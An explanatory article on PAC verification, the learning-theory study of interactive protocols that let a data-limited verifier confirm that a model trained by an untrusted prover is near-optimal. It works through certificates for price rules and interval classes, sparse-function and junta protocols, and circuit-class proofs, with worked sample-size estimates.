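# Can PAC verification show that a delivered neural network is near-optimal?

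## What it means to verify that a trained model is near-optimal

PAC verification is a part of learning theory that deals with models someone else has trained. One party, the prover, trains a model and gives it to another, the verifier, who has less data and computing power and does not trust the prover. The two can exchange messages before the verifier decides whether to accept the model. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard Leslie Valiant set for machine learning in 1984, which requires a learner to arrive, with high probability, at a model that is nearly right. PAC verification applies a similar standard to the verifier.

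Shafer (2026) used a sale to explain the setting in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, presented to students of MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026). A seller claims to have collected plenty of good data and trained a good model on it, and offers the model for $1,000,000. The model is 80% accurate on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples that the seller kept out of training. The buyer must decide whether to accept the offer.

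The buyer might doubt that the model is 80% accurate, or might believe it and wonder whether 80% is any good. Suppose the buyer is a shop, and the model predicts which orders customers will send back. If customers keep 80% of their orders, a rule that always predicts "kept" is also 80% accurate, and it is free. If half of all orders come back, for reasons the shop's records mostly don't capture, 80% could be remarkably good. Shafer advises the buyer to compare the model with a benchmark. The rest of the theory depends on what the benchmark is and how anyone could establish it without redoing the seller's work.

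### Loss, class and optimum

The *distribution*, D, is the source of labelled examples (x, y), where x is an input and y is its correct label, 0 or 1. For the shop, D is the stream of future orders, each labelled with whether it was returned. Both parties can learn about D only by drawing samples from it.

The *loss* of a model h, written L(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from D. The accuracy of h is 1 − L(h). A model that mislabels one order in five has a loss of 0.2 and an accuracy of 0.8.

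A *hypothesis class*, H, is the fixed set of functions that a model is compared against. It might contain every network of one architecture, under every setting of the weights. A much smaller class for the shop would be the price rules "orders above price p come back", one for each p. The *class optimum*, L(H), is the lowest loss in the class (strictly the infimum, since no function in the class may attain it). If the best price rule mislabels 12% of orders, L(H) is 0.12. A model h is *near-optimal*, or ε-good, when L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, where ε is the excess loss the buyer will tolerate.

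How large L(H) can be depends on the assumptions about the labels. In the *realizable* setting, some member of the class has zero loss. For example, if y records whether an order earned free delivery, and the shop grants free delivery above a fixed price, then one of the price rules is always right. The *agnostic* setting drops that assumption. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the usual reasons for dropping it: labels can be noisy or inconsistent, or can follow a relationship that the class cannot represent. If two customers place identical orders and only one returns hers, no function of the order predicts both outcomes correctly. Since a loss near zero may be impossible in this setting, the learner's target is the best member of the class.

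The *VC dimension* d of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how rich the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Price rules have VC dimension 1 because moving p can give a single order either label, but no rule marks the cheaper of two orders as returned and the more expensive one as kept. By a classical theorem, an agnostic learner needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples to come within ε of the class optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can achieve this by choosing the member of the class that makes the fewest errors on that many examples, a procedure called empirical risk minimization.

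### The definition

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s as a way for a powerful party to convince a weaker one that doesn't trust it. A common illustration has a colour-blind verifier holding two balls, which the prover says differ in colour. The verifier hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, then shows them again and asks whether they moved. If the colours differ, an honest prover answers correctly every time, so the verifier accepts the true claim. This property is called *completeness*. If the balls are identical, any prover can only guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. This illustrates *soundness*, which means the verifier almost never accepts a false claim, whatever strategy the prover uses.

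Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, carried the idea over to trained models. Shafer was one of the four authors, and the paper appeared at a theory conference in 2021. In their setting the verifier and the prover each have their own access to data from D. They exchange messages, and at the end the verifier outputs either a model h or the word "reject". A class H is PAC verifiable if some verifier and some honest prover meet two conditions for every distribution D and every choice of ε and δ above zero:

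- Completeness: when the verifier talks to the honest prover, then with probability at least 1 − δ it does not reject, and L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.
- Soundness: when the verifier talks to any prover at all, including one with unlimited computing power, then with probability at least 1 − δ it either rejects or outputs an h with L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

Under the soundness condition, the verifier accepts a bad model with probability at most δ. This is different from the share of accepted models that are bad. If every seller is dishonest, every accepted model may be bad, even if δ = 0.01 and the verifier accepts each bad model with probability at most 1%. Soundness also doesn't guarantee that the verifier will accept a good model from a dishonest seller.

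The definition also has a trivial solution, in which a verifier with enough data ignores the prover and trains its own model. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call a proof system interesting when verification uses far fewer resources than learning, whether that means fewer examples or examples that are easier to obtain. They also require *double efficiency*, meaning that the verifier and the honest prover both run in polynomial time. A real seller could not use a protocol that required the honest prover to solve an intractable problem.

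*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) separates three versions of the "every distribution" clause by what they assume about the inputs. None of them restricts the labels. Distribution-free verification assumes nothing about the inputs, as above. Distribution-specific verification takes the distribution of inputs as known and fixed, and both guarantees hold only if that assumption is true. In testable verification, the honest prover's success depends on the assumption but soundness does not. If the shop's orders don't follow the assumed pattern, a testable protocol might reject a good model, but it still protects the buyer from a bad one.

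### One side of the inequality is easy to measure

The condition L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε has two unknowns, and L(h) is much easier to estimate than L(H) because h is one fixed function. The buyer can estimate L(h) by drawing fresh orders, running the model on them and computing the fraction of mistakes. The number of orders needed depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the network. This *accuracy check* lets a buyer who doubts the 80% figure test it.

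L(H) is the minimum loss over every network in the class H, so testing individual networks can only give an upper bound on it. If the buyer finds a network in H with a loss of 0.12, then L(H) is at most 0.12, and a seller's model with a loss of 0.20 fails for ε = 0.05. If the buyer tries a thousand networks and all of them do worse than the seller's model, an untried one could still do better. To accept the model, the buyer needs a *lower* bound on L(H). If L(H) ≥ ℓ, then any model with L(h) ≤ ℓ + ε also satisfies L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. For the seller's loss of 0.20 and ε = 0.05, the buyer needs good reason to believe that no network in the class has a loss below 0.15.

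The lowest error rate that any member of H achieves on a sample is an unreliable estimate of the class optimum when H is rich relative to the sample size. Suppose customers return orders on the toss of a fair coin. Every rule then has a loss of 0.5, so the class optimum is 0.5. But if H can label the buyer's sample in every possible way, some member fits the sample perfectly, and the estimate is zero. For the estimate to be reliable on every distribution, the sample has to grow in proportion to the VC dimension, and a buyer with that much data could train the model alone.

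Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model whose loss is 15%. It could be "amazingly-good" compared with the other members of H, or very poor, and it may be hard to tell which when the class is large and complicated. For example, if a random process flips 14% of the labels on one task, no function can have a loss below 14%, and the model is within one percentage point of the best possible. If another task has clean labels and some other network in the class gets only 1% wrong, the model is far from optimal, even though an accuracy check measures the same 15% loss on both tasks.

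The buyer therefore needs a *near-optimality check*, in which the prover supplies the missing lower bound in a form that the verifier can test. Goldwasser and colleagues built such proofs for some simple classes. The bound need not refer to a class of functions. Shafer (2023), in *Topics in the Theory of Learning*, describes the aim more loosely as proving that a hypothesis "is competitive with some benchmark", such as the best member of a reference class.

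A scientist who replicates a study can use an ordinary sample to check whether the published rule performs as stated. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that the second check is still needed because many findings also contain a hidden claim about the alternatives. They imagine a study reporting that people who play the accordion are more likely to develop a certain cancer. The correlation may be real and still come from age, if accordion players tend to be old. Controlling for age amounts to claiming that the accordion rule beats the rules that rely on age instead, which is a claim about a whole class of rules. Negative results are an even clearer example. "No genetic variant on this chromosome is associated with the disease" means that a rule that ignores the genome does about as well as any rule based on one of the variants. Confirming the accuracy of the rule that ignores the genome would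 not show whether the finding is true.

### When the loss is already low

There is an exception when L(h) ≤ ε. Losses cannot be negative, so L(H) ≥ 0 for every class H. It follows that L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, so the model is ε-good. The buyer's accuracy check therefore also establishes near-optimality relative to every class, including architectures not yet invented.

Goldwasser and colleagues turn this into a protocol for the realizable setting. The prover sends a model. The verifier draws on the order of 1/ε² examples, enough to estimate the model's loss to within ε/10 with probability at least 9/10, and accepts if the model gets at most a fraction 0.9ε of them wrong. A model whose true loss is at most 0.8ε then passes, and one whose true loss exceeds ε fails, each with probability at least 9/10. Learning a model that good from scratch takes at least on the order of d/ε examples. The verifier's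 sample size doesn't depend on d, so the saving grows without limit as d increases.

Soundness does not depend on the realizability assumption, because a model with a loss above ε fails the test whatever the class optimum is. The assumption only guarantees that an honest seller has a model that will pass. Goldwasser and colleagues note that L(H) ≤ ε/2 is enough for this. In that case, an honest seller who learns to within 0.3ε of the optimum has a model with a loss of at most 0.8ε.

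The exception applies when the loss is within the buyer's tolerance. A network with a loss of 0.5% is within half a percentage point of the best network of any architecture, so a buyer who tolerates a one-point gap needs no further check. The same reasoning shows only that the seller's 80%-accurate model is within 20 points of the best, which is true of every model with that accuracy and hardly justifies paying a million dollars. When the loss exceeds the tolerance, the accuracy check doesn't settle whether the model is near-optimal.

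### Why a proof of training is not enough

Cryptography seems to offer a way around the problem. The seller could prove that the training run took place exactly as described, and the buyer could check the proof without repeating the run. When Goldwasser and colleagues wrote, general methods for proving computations required too much computation for heavy machine-learning work. That has begun to change. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers are now formalizing and prototyping zero-knowledge proofs of training, which show that a model came from a stated procedure without revealing the data or the weights.

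Goldwasser and colleagues object that a proof of computation shows only that the provider did what it promised, and the resulting model can still be bad. The training data may be skewed, by malice or by accident. Even with good data and a correct training run, a neural network can get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although much better settings exist. They want the verifier to reject such a model even if it was computed correctly.

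The recent systems confirm this, since neither guarantees anything about how the delivered model compares with others the trainer could have produced. In *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a popular method for training decision trees, a valid proof establishes that the prover knows a dataset and a model that the training algorithm produces from it. A seller who trained only on orders from a single December could still produce a valid proof. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers language models, soundness means that a trainer cannot swap in other weights, change the declared architecture or objective, or claim a score on a public set of sequences that the committed weights do not attain. The last guarantee is a form of accuracy check, but it applies to a fixed public set, and the buyer cares about accuracy on fresh draws from D.

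By the classical theorem, a proof of training implies near-optimality if the dataset is a fresh random sample from D, if it is large enough for the VC dimension of the class, and if the algorithm finds the member of the class with the fewest errors on it. The verifier cannot confirm the first condition from a proof about a fixed dataset, because it knows D only through its own samples. The third condition is a mathematical property of the algorithm, and the usual way of training a neural network, by small successive adjustments to the weights, has no general guarantee of reaching that minimum number of errors.

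## How a prover can bound the best achievable error for simple classes

For a few simple classes, the verifier can check a prover's lower bound on the class's best achievable error using fewer examples than training would take, or examples that are easier to get. The class of price rules is the easiest case to follow.

### A certificate for price rules

Suppose that 10% of the shop's orders cost less than $30 and came back, and another 10% cost $50 or more and stayed with the customer. A price rule predicts that orders at or above some price p come back and the rest are kept. If p is $30 or less, the rule is wrong about the 10% that cost $50 or more and were kept. If p is above $30, it is wrong about the 10% that cost less than $30 and came back. Every price rule therefore has a loss of at least 0.10, including rules that nobody has tried.

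Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of prices a *certificate of loss*. In general, the certificate consists of two prices a ≤ b and a number ℓ, and the prover claims that returned orders below a and kept orders at or above b each make up a fraction ℓ of all orders. The verifier checks this by counting both kinds in a fresh sample. About log(1/δ)/η² orders are enough to confirm the two fractions to within a small error η, and then L(H) ≥ ℓ − η.

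An honest prover can always find a certificate for half of the class optimum. The best cutoff p* misclassifies returned orders below it and kept orders at or above it, and these two kinds of mistake add up to L(H). If both are equally common, the prover sets a = b = p*. If the returned orders below p* are more common, the prover lowers a from p* until the returned orders below a make up exactly L(H)/2. There must be at least as many kept orders as returned ones between a and p*, since otherwise a would be a better cutoff than p*. The prover can therefore also lower b from p*, without passing a, until the kept orders at or above b make up L(H)/2. The opposite case is symmetric.

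The certificate's lower bound can be as low as half the class optimum. In the earlier coin-toss example the class optimum is 0.5, and the best certificate sets both prices at the median order price. Returned orders below the median make up a quarter of all orders, and so do kept orders above it, so the certificate establishes only that L(H) ≥ 0.25.

The protocol built on these certificates therefore has a weaker guarantee than the definition of PAC verification requires. The prover sends a model, a certificate and the number ℓ, and the verifier accepts if the certificate is valid and the model's loss is at most about 2ℓ. An accepted model satisfies L(h) ≤ 2·L(H) + ε. If the best price rule has a loss of 0.12, the buyer might get one with a loss of 0.24. In the coin-toss case, the best loss is 0.5, so the bound is at least 1 and every model meets it.

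### Many cutoffs at once

A prover is unnecessary for learning a single price rule, because checking the certificate takes about as many examples as learning the rule from scratch. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a prover does reduce the number of examples needed for *multi-thresholds*, which for the shop would be rules that give each of d product categories its own cutoff. This class has VC dimension d, so learning it without a prover takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

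A certificate for the larger class is a list of d certificates, one for each category, and the lower bound on the loss is the sum of their bounds. The verifier checks the list as a whole, because checking the entries one by one would take as much data as learning. Each category has two groups of orders: returned orders below its lower price and kept orders at or above its higher price. All other orders form one more group, for a total of 2d + 1. The prover's list assigns a probability to every group, and the verifier has to decide whether its own orders come from that distribution.

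Statisticians call this an *identity test*, and it needs far fewer examples than estimating the probabilities would. With N outcomes, the number of examples grows like √N, because the test can use aggregate signs, such as how often outcomes repeat. If you draw cards with replacement from a deck of N different cards, repeats start to appear after roughly √N draws. If half of the cards are missing and the others are twice as likely, repeats are about twice as frequent, which you can notice long before seeing every card.

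The verifier in this protocol needs on the order of √d·log d examples for a fixed ε. Goldwasser and colleagues also ruled out two other explanations for the saving. A learner working alone still needs on the order of d/log d examples to reach the relaxed target, 2·L(H) + ε, so the saving does not come from the target being easy to reach without help. Estimating the class optimum without the prover is at least as hard as estimating how many different values an unknown distribution takes, which also requires about d/log d examples, so the verifier cannot be estimating the optimum by itself.

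The bounds on how much data each side needs are less favorable in other respects. The verifier's bound grows like 1/ε⁶, a factor of a million at ε = 0.1, although Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better test would reduce this to 1/ε². The honest prover's bound grows like d³, so it needs much more data than someone who only wants to learn a good rule. This is because the identity test is guaranteed to accept a description only if it is very accurate, so a prover with slightly noisy probabilities might fail.

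### Price bands, without the factor of two

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removes the factor of two for unions of d intervals, a class with VC dimension 2d. For example, a rule in this class could predict a return when the price falls in any of d bands and "kept" otherwise. The prover sends a coarse table of the data instead of a model or a certificate of loss, and the verifier finds the best rule from the table.

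1. The prover draws its own sample and cuts the price range into k = 12d/ε cells, so that each cell contains the same number of sampled orders.
2. It sends the cell boundaries and two numbers for each cell: the fraction of all orders that fall in the cell and came back, and the fraction that fall in it and stayed with the customer.
3. The verifier rejects if the two numbers for any cell do not add up to 1/k.
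4. The verifier draws its own orders, replaces each price with the cell that contains it, and runs an identity test of these orders against the table. The table has 2k entries, one for each combination of cell and label.
5. If the test passes, the verifier computes which set of d bands makes the fewest errors on the table, and outputs it.

The table doesn't record where each order falls within its cell, but this hardly matters because d bands have only 2d endpoints. In a cell without an endpoint, the rule makes the same prediction for every order, and the table gives the exact number of wrong predictions. At most 2d cells contain an endpoint, and according to the table they hold at most 2d/k = ε/6 of all orders. Except with small probability, a dishonest prover who passes the identity test can distort the table by at most ε/6. This distortion can add error twice, once in the share of orders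 in the endpoint cells and once in the labels, so any rule's loss on the table is within ε/2 of its true loss. The rule with the lowest loss on the table is therefore within ε of the class optimum, which is the full guarantee L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε.

In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, the verifier needs at most on the order of √d·log(1/δ)/ε^2.5 examples, and the honest prover at most on the order of (d²·log(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε⁴. Both run in time polynomial in their sample sizes. The dependence on √d is the best possible, since Mutreja and Shafer also prove that for every class of VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least about √d examples if the protocol must work on every distribution.

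With 100 price bands and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the table has about d/ε = 1,000 entries, so the identity test needs about √1000/0.01 ≈ 3,200 orders. Learning needs about 200/0.01 = 20,000, so the verifier seems to need less than a sixth as much data as a learner.

The constants reverse this comparison. The protocol's table has 24d/ε = 24,000 entries, and the identity test has to run at a precision of ε/6 instead of ε. The estimate becomes √24,000 × 3,600, or about 560,000 orders, which is 28 times the figure for learning. If every other constant is 1, including the one for learning, the verifier saves data only above about 78,000 bands. A tighter analysis would probably lower that threshold. But the result describes how the data requirements grow, and a shop with 100 price bands would do better to train its own model.

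The seller needs even more orders. For the same 100 bands, the honest prover's bound is around 700 million, again ignoring constants, because the prover's table has to be accurate enough to pass the identity test. A seller who needed only 20,000 orders to find a good rule would need tens of thousands of times as many to prove that the rule is good.

### When the verifier can't choose its examples

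The verifier can also use a weaker kind of data than the prover. Suppose that an order record has n yes/no facts and that the prover can make *queries*, which let it pick any record and learn its label. For the shop, this would mean running an experiment with an order of its own design. The verifier sees only random records with their labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues built a protocol of this type for *Fourier-sparse* functions. A *parity* picks a subset of the n facts and checks whether an odd number of them are true. Any function of the record is a weighted sum of parities, and the weight of a parity, its Fourier coefficient, measures how well the parity predicts the function. If the parity and the function agree on 60% of records and disagree on 40%, the coefficient is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A t-sparse function has at most t nonzero coefficients. Goldwasser and colleagues say this broad class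 covers decision trees and some shallow logical circuits. Their protocol assumes that every possible record is equally likely and that each record has one fixed label, and real orders would satisfy neither assumption.

Knowing the *heavy* coefficients, those of size at least some cutoff τ, is enough to find a good sparse approximation. There are at most 1/τ² of them, or 100 at τ = 0.1. Any one coefficient is easy to estimate from random records, but it is hard to know which ones to estimate, because 50 yes/no facts give 2⁵⁰ parities, about a million billion. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, from a 1989 cryptography paper, finds the heavy ones efficiently using queries. No efficient algorithm can find them without queries if a widely held assumption called *learning parity with noise* is true.

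If a prover with query access sent the list of heavy parities, including some that aren't heavy would do no harm, because the verifier would estimate their coefficients and find them small. But a dishonest prover could omit a heavy parity, and the verifier couldn't find it by searching. So in the *interactive Goldreich–Levin* protocol, the verifier runs the algorithm itself and asks the prover only for the labels the algorithm needs. It hides requests for records whose labels it already knows among the others.

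In each round the verifier starts with a few random labelled records. It picks one of the n facts at random, flips that fact in every record, and forms all the combinations of the flipped records (adding them bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0). It sends the prover a description of this set that does not reveal the original records. For each of the n facts, the prover must flip that fact in every record in the set and return the labels of the resulting records. Flipping the chosen fact a second time restores the verifier's original records, so the prover's answers must include their labels. The verifier rejects if any of those labels is wrong.

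A prover who lies about more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for some fact gets caught with probability at least τ/(4n) per round. For n = 50 facts and τ = 0.1, this bound is 1 in 2,000, so the verifier runs a few thousand rounds, or more if it wants a smaller δ.

The verifier then recovers the heavy parities from the answers. Flipping a fact changes the value of a parity exactly when the fact belongs to the parity's subset. The verifier guesses the values that a heavy parity takes on the set of combinations, compares them with the returned labels, and takes a majority vote for each fact on whether flipping it matters. The set is small enough to try every possible guess. For a heavy parity, the right guess leads to the right subset with high probability, because the labels agree with the parity (or with its opposite) on at least a fraction 1/2 + τ/2 of all records. Lies about a fraction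 τ/4 of the answers are too few to overturn that majority. Finally, the verifier estimates the coefficients on the resulting list from fresh random records and outputs the weighted sum, whose loss is within ε of the best t-sparse function. (The loss here is the squared error, since the sum need not equal 0 or 1.)

The verifier's sample in this protocol grows with n. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) removed that dependence. Its verifier sorts the parities at random into enough groups that, with high probability, no group contains more than one heavy parity. It can then estimate the size of the largest coefficient in a group without knowing which parity it belongs to. To do this, it adds the fourth powers of the group's coefficients and takes the fourth root. Fourth powers shrink small numbers so much that the largest coefficient dominates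 the sum, and the verifier can estimate the sum from a number of labels that doesn't depend on n.

The prover then only has to name the heavy parities. The verifier estimates each named parity's coefficient and compares it with the largest coefficient in that parity's group, so it catches a prover who names the wrong one. The verifier needs a constant number of random examples to find the single heaviest parity up to a small constant error, however many facts each record contains.

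This verifier still needs the labels of particular records, and it gets them from the prover in a similar way. Among its Q requests, it hides one random record whose label it already knows. Each request on its own looks like a uniformly random record, so the prover can't tell which one the verifier can check. The verifier catches a single lie with probability 1/Q, so repeating the exchange about Q times makes it likely to catch a prover that keeps lying. This takes on the order of Q² random examples in total.

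Gur and colleagues use the same conversion for *juntas*, which are functions that depend on only k of the n facts, where the k facts are not known in advance. They start from an algorithm that estimates the distance between the labels and the nearest junta, which is the lowest error any junta can achieve. The prover finds a good junta and answers requests for labels. The verifier needs about 2^k examples times a polynomial in k/ε, regardless of n. This saves only a modest amount of data, because the honest prover needs only about k·2^k·log(n)/ε² examples, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. Gur and colleagues do not state the polynomial, so the verifier could need more examples than the prover when n is moderate.

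### A class where the prover hardly helps

Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verification needs as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. For a given d, there are 2d² possible inputs, and the class is a random selection of functions that each label exactly half of the inputs 1 and the rest 0. Its VC dimension is at most on the order of d·log d, so about that many examples are enough to learn it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a verifier needs at least on the order of d examples, whatever access to the data the prover has.

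The proof compares two situations in which every label is 1. In the first, all inputs are equally likely and every function in the class is wrong on half of them, so the class optimum is 0.5. The verifier must be willing to accept some function here when the prover is honest. In the second, the only inputs that occur are the half that some function f in the class labels 1, so the class optimum is 0. A dishonest prover in the second situation can behave as if the first held.

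A verifier with far fewer than d examples can't tell the two situations apart. For d = 100 there are 20,000 inputs, and a few dozen draws will rarely contain a repeat in either situation. The verifier gets a short list of different inputs, all labelled 1, and the class is large enough that many choices of f fit the list. It therefore outputs the same function whichever of these f generated the data. But any two functions in the class label such different sets of inputs 1 that no single output can be near-optimal for both.

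This lower bound applies only to *proper* verification, in which the verifier must output a member of the class or reject. If the verifier may output any function, the prover can send the rule "always 1", and a simple accuracy check confirms that its loss is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues leave the general case open. Mutreja and Shafer think some classes probably require this many samples for every verifier, which would mean that VC dimension alone doesn't determine how many samples verification needs.

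### What a network class would need

In all the successful protocols, a small amount of information about the data determines the class optimum at least approximately, and the verifier can check that information with random examples. The information is two prices and a fraction for price rules, a table of cells for price bands, and a list of heavy parities for sparse functions. In the class constructed to be hard, the optimum depends on which of the 2d² inputs carry the probability, and this cannot be summarized briefly.

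Mutreja and Shafer trace their result to the low "surface area" of the class, meaning that a rule with few endpoints changes its prediction in few places. They suggest that similar proofs might work for other classes. A natural one to try is a single artificial neuron, which adds up its n inputs with weights and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a cutoff. Dividing the range of each input into m slices makes a grid of mⁿ cells. The neuron's boundary is a flat surface that passes through at most a fraction n/m of the cells, so m = n/ε slices are enough to keep this fraction to ε. With only 10 inputs and ε = 0.1, the grid has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ cells. Even if the inputs are spread evenly over the grid, the identity test would need on the order of 10¹² examples, while learning the neuron takes about 1,100 because its VC dimension is 11. An ordinary grid therefore fails even for the smallest possible network,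 though a cleverer partition may exist.

None of Goldwasser and colleagues, Mutreja and Shafer, or Gur and colleagues states an unconditional protocol with an efficient honest prover for a class of neural networks, even networks with one layer. The nearest results are about circuits. Gur and colleagues can verify circuits with a fixed number of layers built from AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, again for uniformly random inputs and a prover with queries. Both parties need more than polynomial time but much less than exponential time, and the output's error is only guaranteed to be within a factor of the optimum, where the factor grows slowly with n.

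The method extends to richer circuits if an efficient test can separate functions close to the class from a large share of all functions. These circuits include TC⁰, whose gates behave like neurons with a step output, so they amount to neural networks of fixed depth. The condition is demanding for TC⁰ because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such circuits can compute functions that no efficient test can tell from random ones. Even with such a test, the guarantee would be loose, allowing a loss of up to n^γ times the class optimum, where n is the number of inputs and γ is some constant between 0 and 1. For 10,000 inputs and γ = 1/2 the factor is 100, so the guarantee is empty once the best network has a loss of 1%.

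These limits apply when the honest prover must be efficient. Gur and colleagues show that without this requirement, a protocol exists for any class of Boolean functions.

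## The case that any network class can be verified

PAC verification can show that a delivered neural network is near-optimal if there is no limit on the honest prover's computing power. Gur and colleagues built a protocol for this setting that works for every finite class H of Boolean circuits and every input distribution. The accepted model h belongs to H and meets the full guarantee L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. The verifier runs in polynomial time and needs only on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labelled examples, however rich the class is.

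The main application is the class of all circuits with at most n^c gates, where n is the number of input bits and c is any fixed number. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn this class on its own, even if some circuit in the class labels every input correctly and the algorithm can choose which inputs to have labelled. A polynomial-time verifier can still obtain a nearly optimal circuit from a prover it does not trust, provided that the prover is powerful enough to find one and prove how good it is.

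### Why a neural network counts as a circuit

Suppose the shop's seller offers a network with a million 8-bit weights. Each weight takes one of 256 values, so the architecture has 256^1,000,000 = 2^8,000,000 possible settings, which is a finite number. Each setting fixes a sequence of additions, multiplications and comparisons on numbers of limited precision, which digital hardware carries out with logic gates. Each network is therefore a circuit, and the theorem covers the class as long as the inputs are bit strings and the output is 0 or 1. The theorem would not cover weights of unlimited precision, but no seller could deliver them.

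Finiteness also limits the VC dimension. To label d inputs in every possible way, a class needs at least 2^d different functions, so the VC dimension is at most log₂|H|. For the million-weight architecture, this bound is 8 million.

The result for circuits with at most n^c gates allows a more demanding benchmark than a single architecture, because the class includes networks of any architecture that can be computed within that limit. In principle, the buyer could ask for a network within five percentage points of the best circuit up to that size.

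### Delegating the search for a better network

In the simpler of Gur and colleagues' two protocols, the verifier first draws an ordinary training sample of m labelled examples, large enough that with high probability every network in H has an error rate on the sample within ε/4 of its true loss. It sends the sample to the prover, which replies with a network h and claims that no network in H beats h on the sample by more than ε/2.

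A single circuit can check this claim using data that both parties hold. It runs every network in H on the sample in parallel, counts how many labels each gets right, and finds the highest count by a knockout tournament. It outputs 1 if h's count is within (ε/2)·m of the highest. With 2^8,000,000 networks, the circuit is extremely wide and the tournament takes 8 million rounds. But the circuit's depth, the number of layers a signal passes through, grows only with powers of log m and log|H|.

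Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum had already designed an interactive proof for computations of this shape. The prover first claims that the last layer outputs 1. The verifier's questions reduce this to a claim about the values in the layer before it, and so on back to the inputs. A layer may have too many values to list, so the parties treat them as values of a low-degree polynomial, and each claim is about that polynomial at a random point. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a false claim about one layer almost always leads to a false claim about the layer before it. The final claim is about the sample itself, and the verifier can check it alone.

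The circuit repeats the same pattern in every copy of the network, so the verifier doesn't have to inspect each gate. The verifier's running time grows with the length of the sample and the depth of the circuit, multiplied by a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Because the size enters only through its logarithm, a polynomial-time verifier can check a search over 2^8,000,000 networks. The verifier always accepts an honest prover and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2 per run, so six runs bring that probability below 2%.

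If the tolerance ε is 0.05, or five percentage points, an accepted network's true loss is at most 1.25 points above its error rate on the sample. That error rate is at most 2.5 points above the sample error rate of the best network in the class, which is at most 1.25 points above that network's true loss. The accepted network's true loss is therefore at most 5 points above the best network's. A network outside this tolerance can be accepted only if the sample is unrepresentative or the prover convinces the verifier of a false claim in the interactive proof, and the verifier can make both arbitrarily unlikely.

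This protocol reduces the verifier's computation but not its data, since the verifier draws as many labelled examples as a learner would. A buyer with that many labelled orders has enough data to train a model and lacks only the computing power to find the best one.

### Hiding known labels among unlabelled points

In the second protocol, the prover does most of the labelling. The protocol assumes that unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain and that each input x has one fixed label, f(x), which the prover can look up.

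1. The verifier draws q = (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) labelled examples and enough unlabelled inputs to make m in total.
2. It removes the labels from its q examples, shuffles them among the other inputs, and sends all m to the prover.
3. The prover returns a label for every input, along with a network h that it claims is within ε/4 of the best in the class on those labels.
4. The verifier compares the prover's labels with the q that it knows, and rejects if any differ.
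5. The two parties run the interactive proof on the sample as the prover labelled it.

As in the protocols for sparse functions, the prover can't tell which inputs the verifier will check. A prover that mislabels a fraction p of the m inputs escapes detection with probability at most (1 − p)^q, which is less than e^(−εq/8) = δ/2 when p > ε/8.

For ε = δ = 0.05, q is 160 × ln 40, or about 590 labelled examples. With these, the verifier has at least a 97.5% chance of catching a prover who mislabels more than 0.625% of the inputs. The number of examples grows only like 1/ε because the verifier needs to find just one wrong label. To estimate an error rate to within ε, as in an accuracy check, it would need on the order of 1/ε² examples.

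A prover who mislabels one input in a thousand gets past the check more than half of the time, but gains very little. Changing a fraction p of the labels changes any network's error rate on the sample by at most p. Write S for the sample with its true labels, S′ for the same inputs with the prover's labels, and h* for the best network in the class. If the prover mislabelled at most ε/8 of the inputs and its claim about h is true, then:

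- L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + ε/4, because the sample is representative.
- L_S(h) ≤ L_S′(h) + ε/8, because few labels are wrong.
- L_S′(h) ≤ L_S′(h*) + ε/4, because no network does much better than h on the prover's labels.
- L_S′(h*) ≤ L_S(h*) + ε/8, again because few labels are wrong.
- L_S(h*) ≤ L(h*) + ε/4, again because the sample is representative.

Together the five steps give L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε, with total failure probability at most δ. The sample is unrepresentative with probability at most δ/2. If it is representative, a prover who wants the verifier to accept a bad network must either mislabel too many inputs or make a false claim in the interactive proof, and either attempt succeeds with probability at most δ/2.

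Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of about √d labelled examples doesn't contradict the 590, because it allows identical inputs to have different labels. The class that Goldwasser and colleagues built to be hard to verify doesn't contradict it either, because the verifier there needs many examples, but only to learn which inputs occur. The verifier in the hidden-label protocol still draws a full-sized sample of unlabelled inputs.

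### What a million weights would cost

The size of the unlabelled sample grows as the VC dimension divided by ε². For a finite class, a standard calculation gives m = 8·ln(4|H|/δ)/ε² as a sufficient size. The natural logarithm of 2^8,000,000 is about 5.5 million, so the formula gives about 18 billion unlabelled inputs, in addition to the buyer's 590 labelled ones. If an order record takes 1,000 bits, the buyer has to send about 2.2 terabytes.

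The seller must label all 18 billion orders, which is more than most shops will ever receive. Even unlimited computing power can't supply these labels, because the seller can't calculate whether a customer returned an order. If each label is instead the answer to a calculation, such as whether a program halts within a thousand steps, the seller can produce labels as fast as its machines run.

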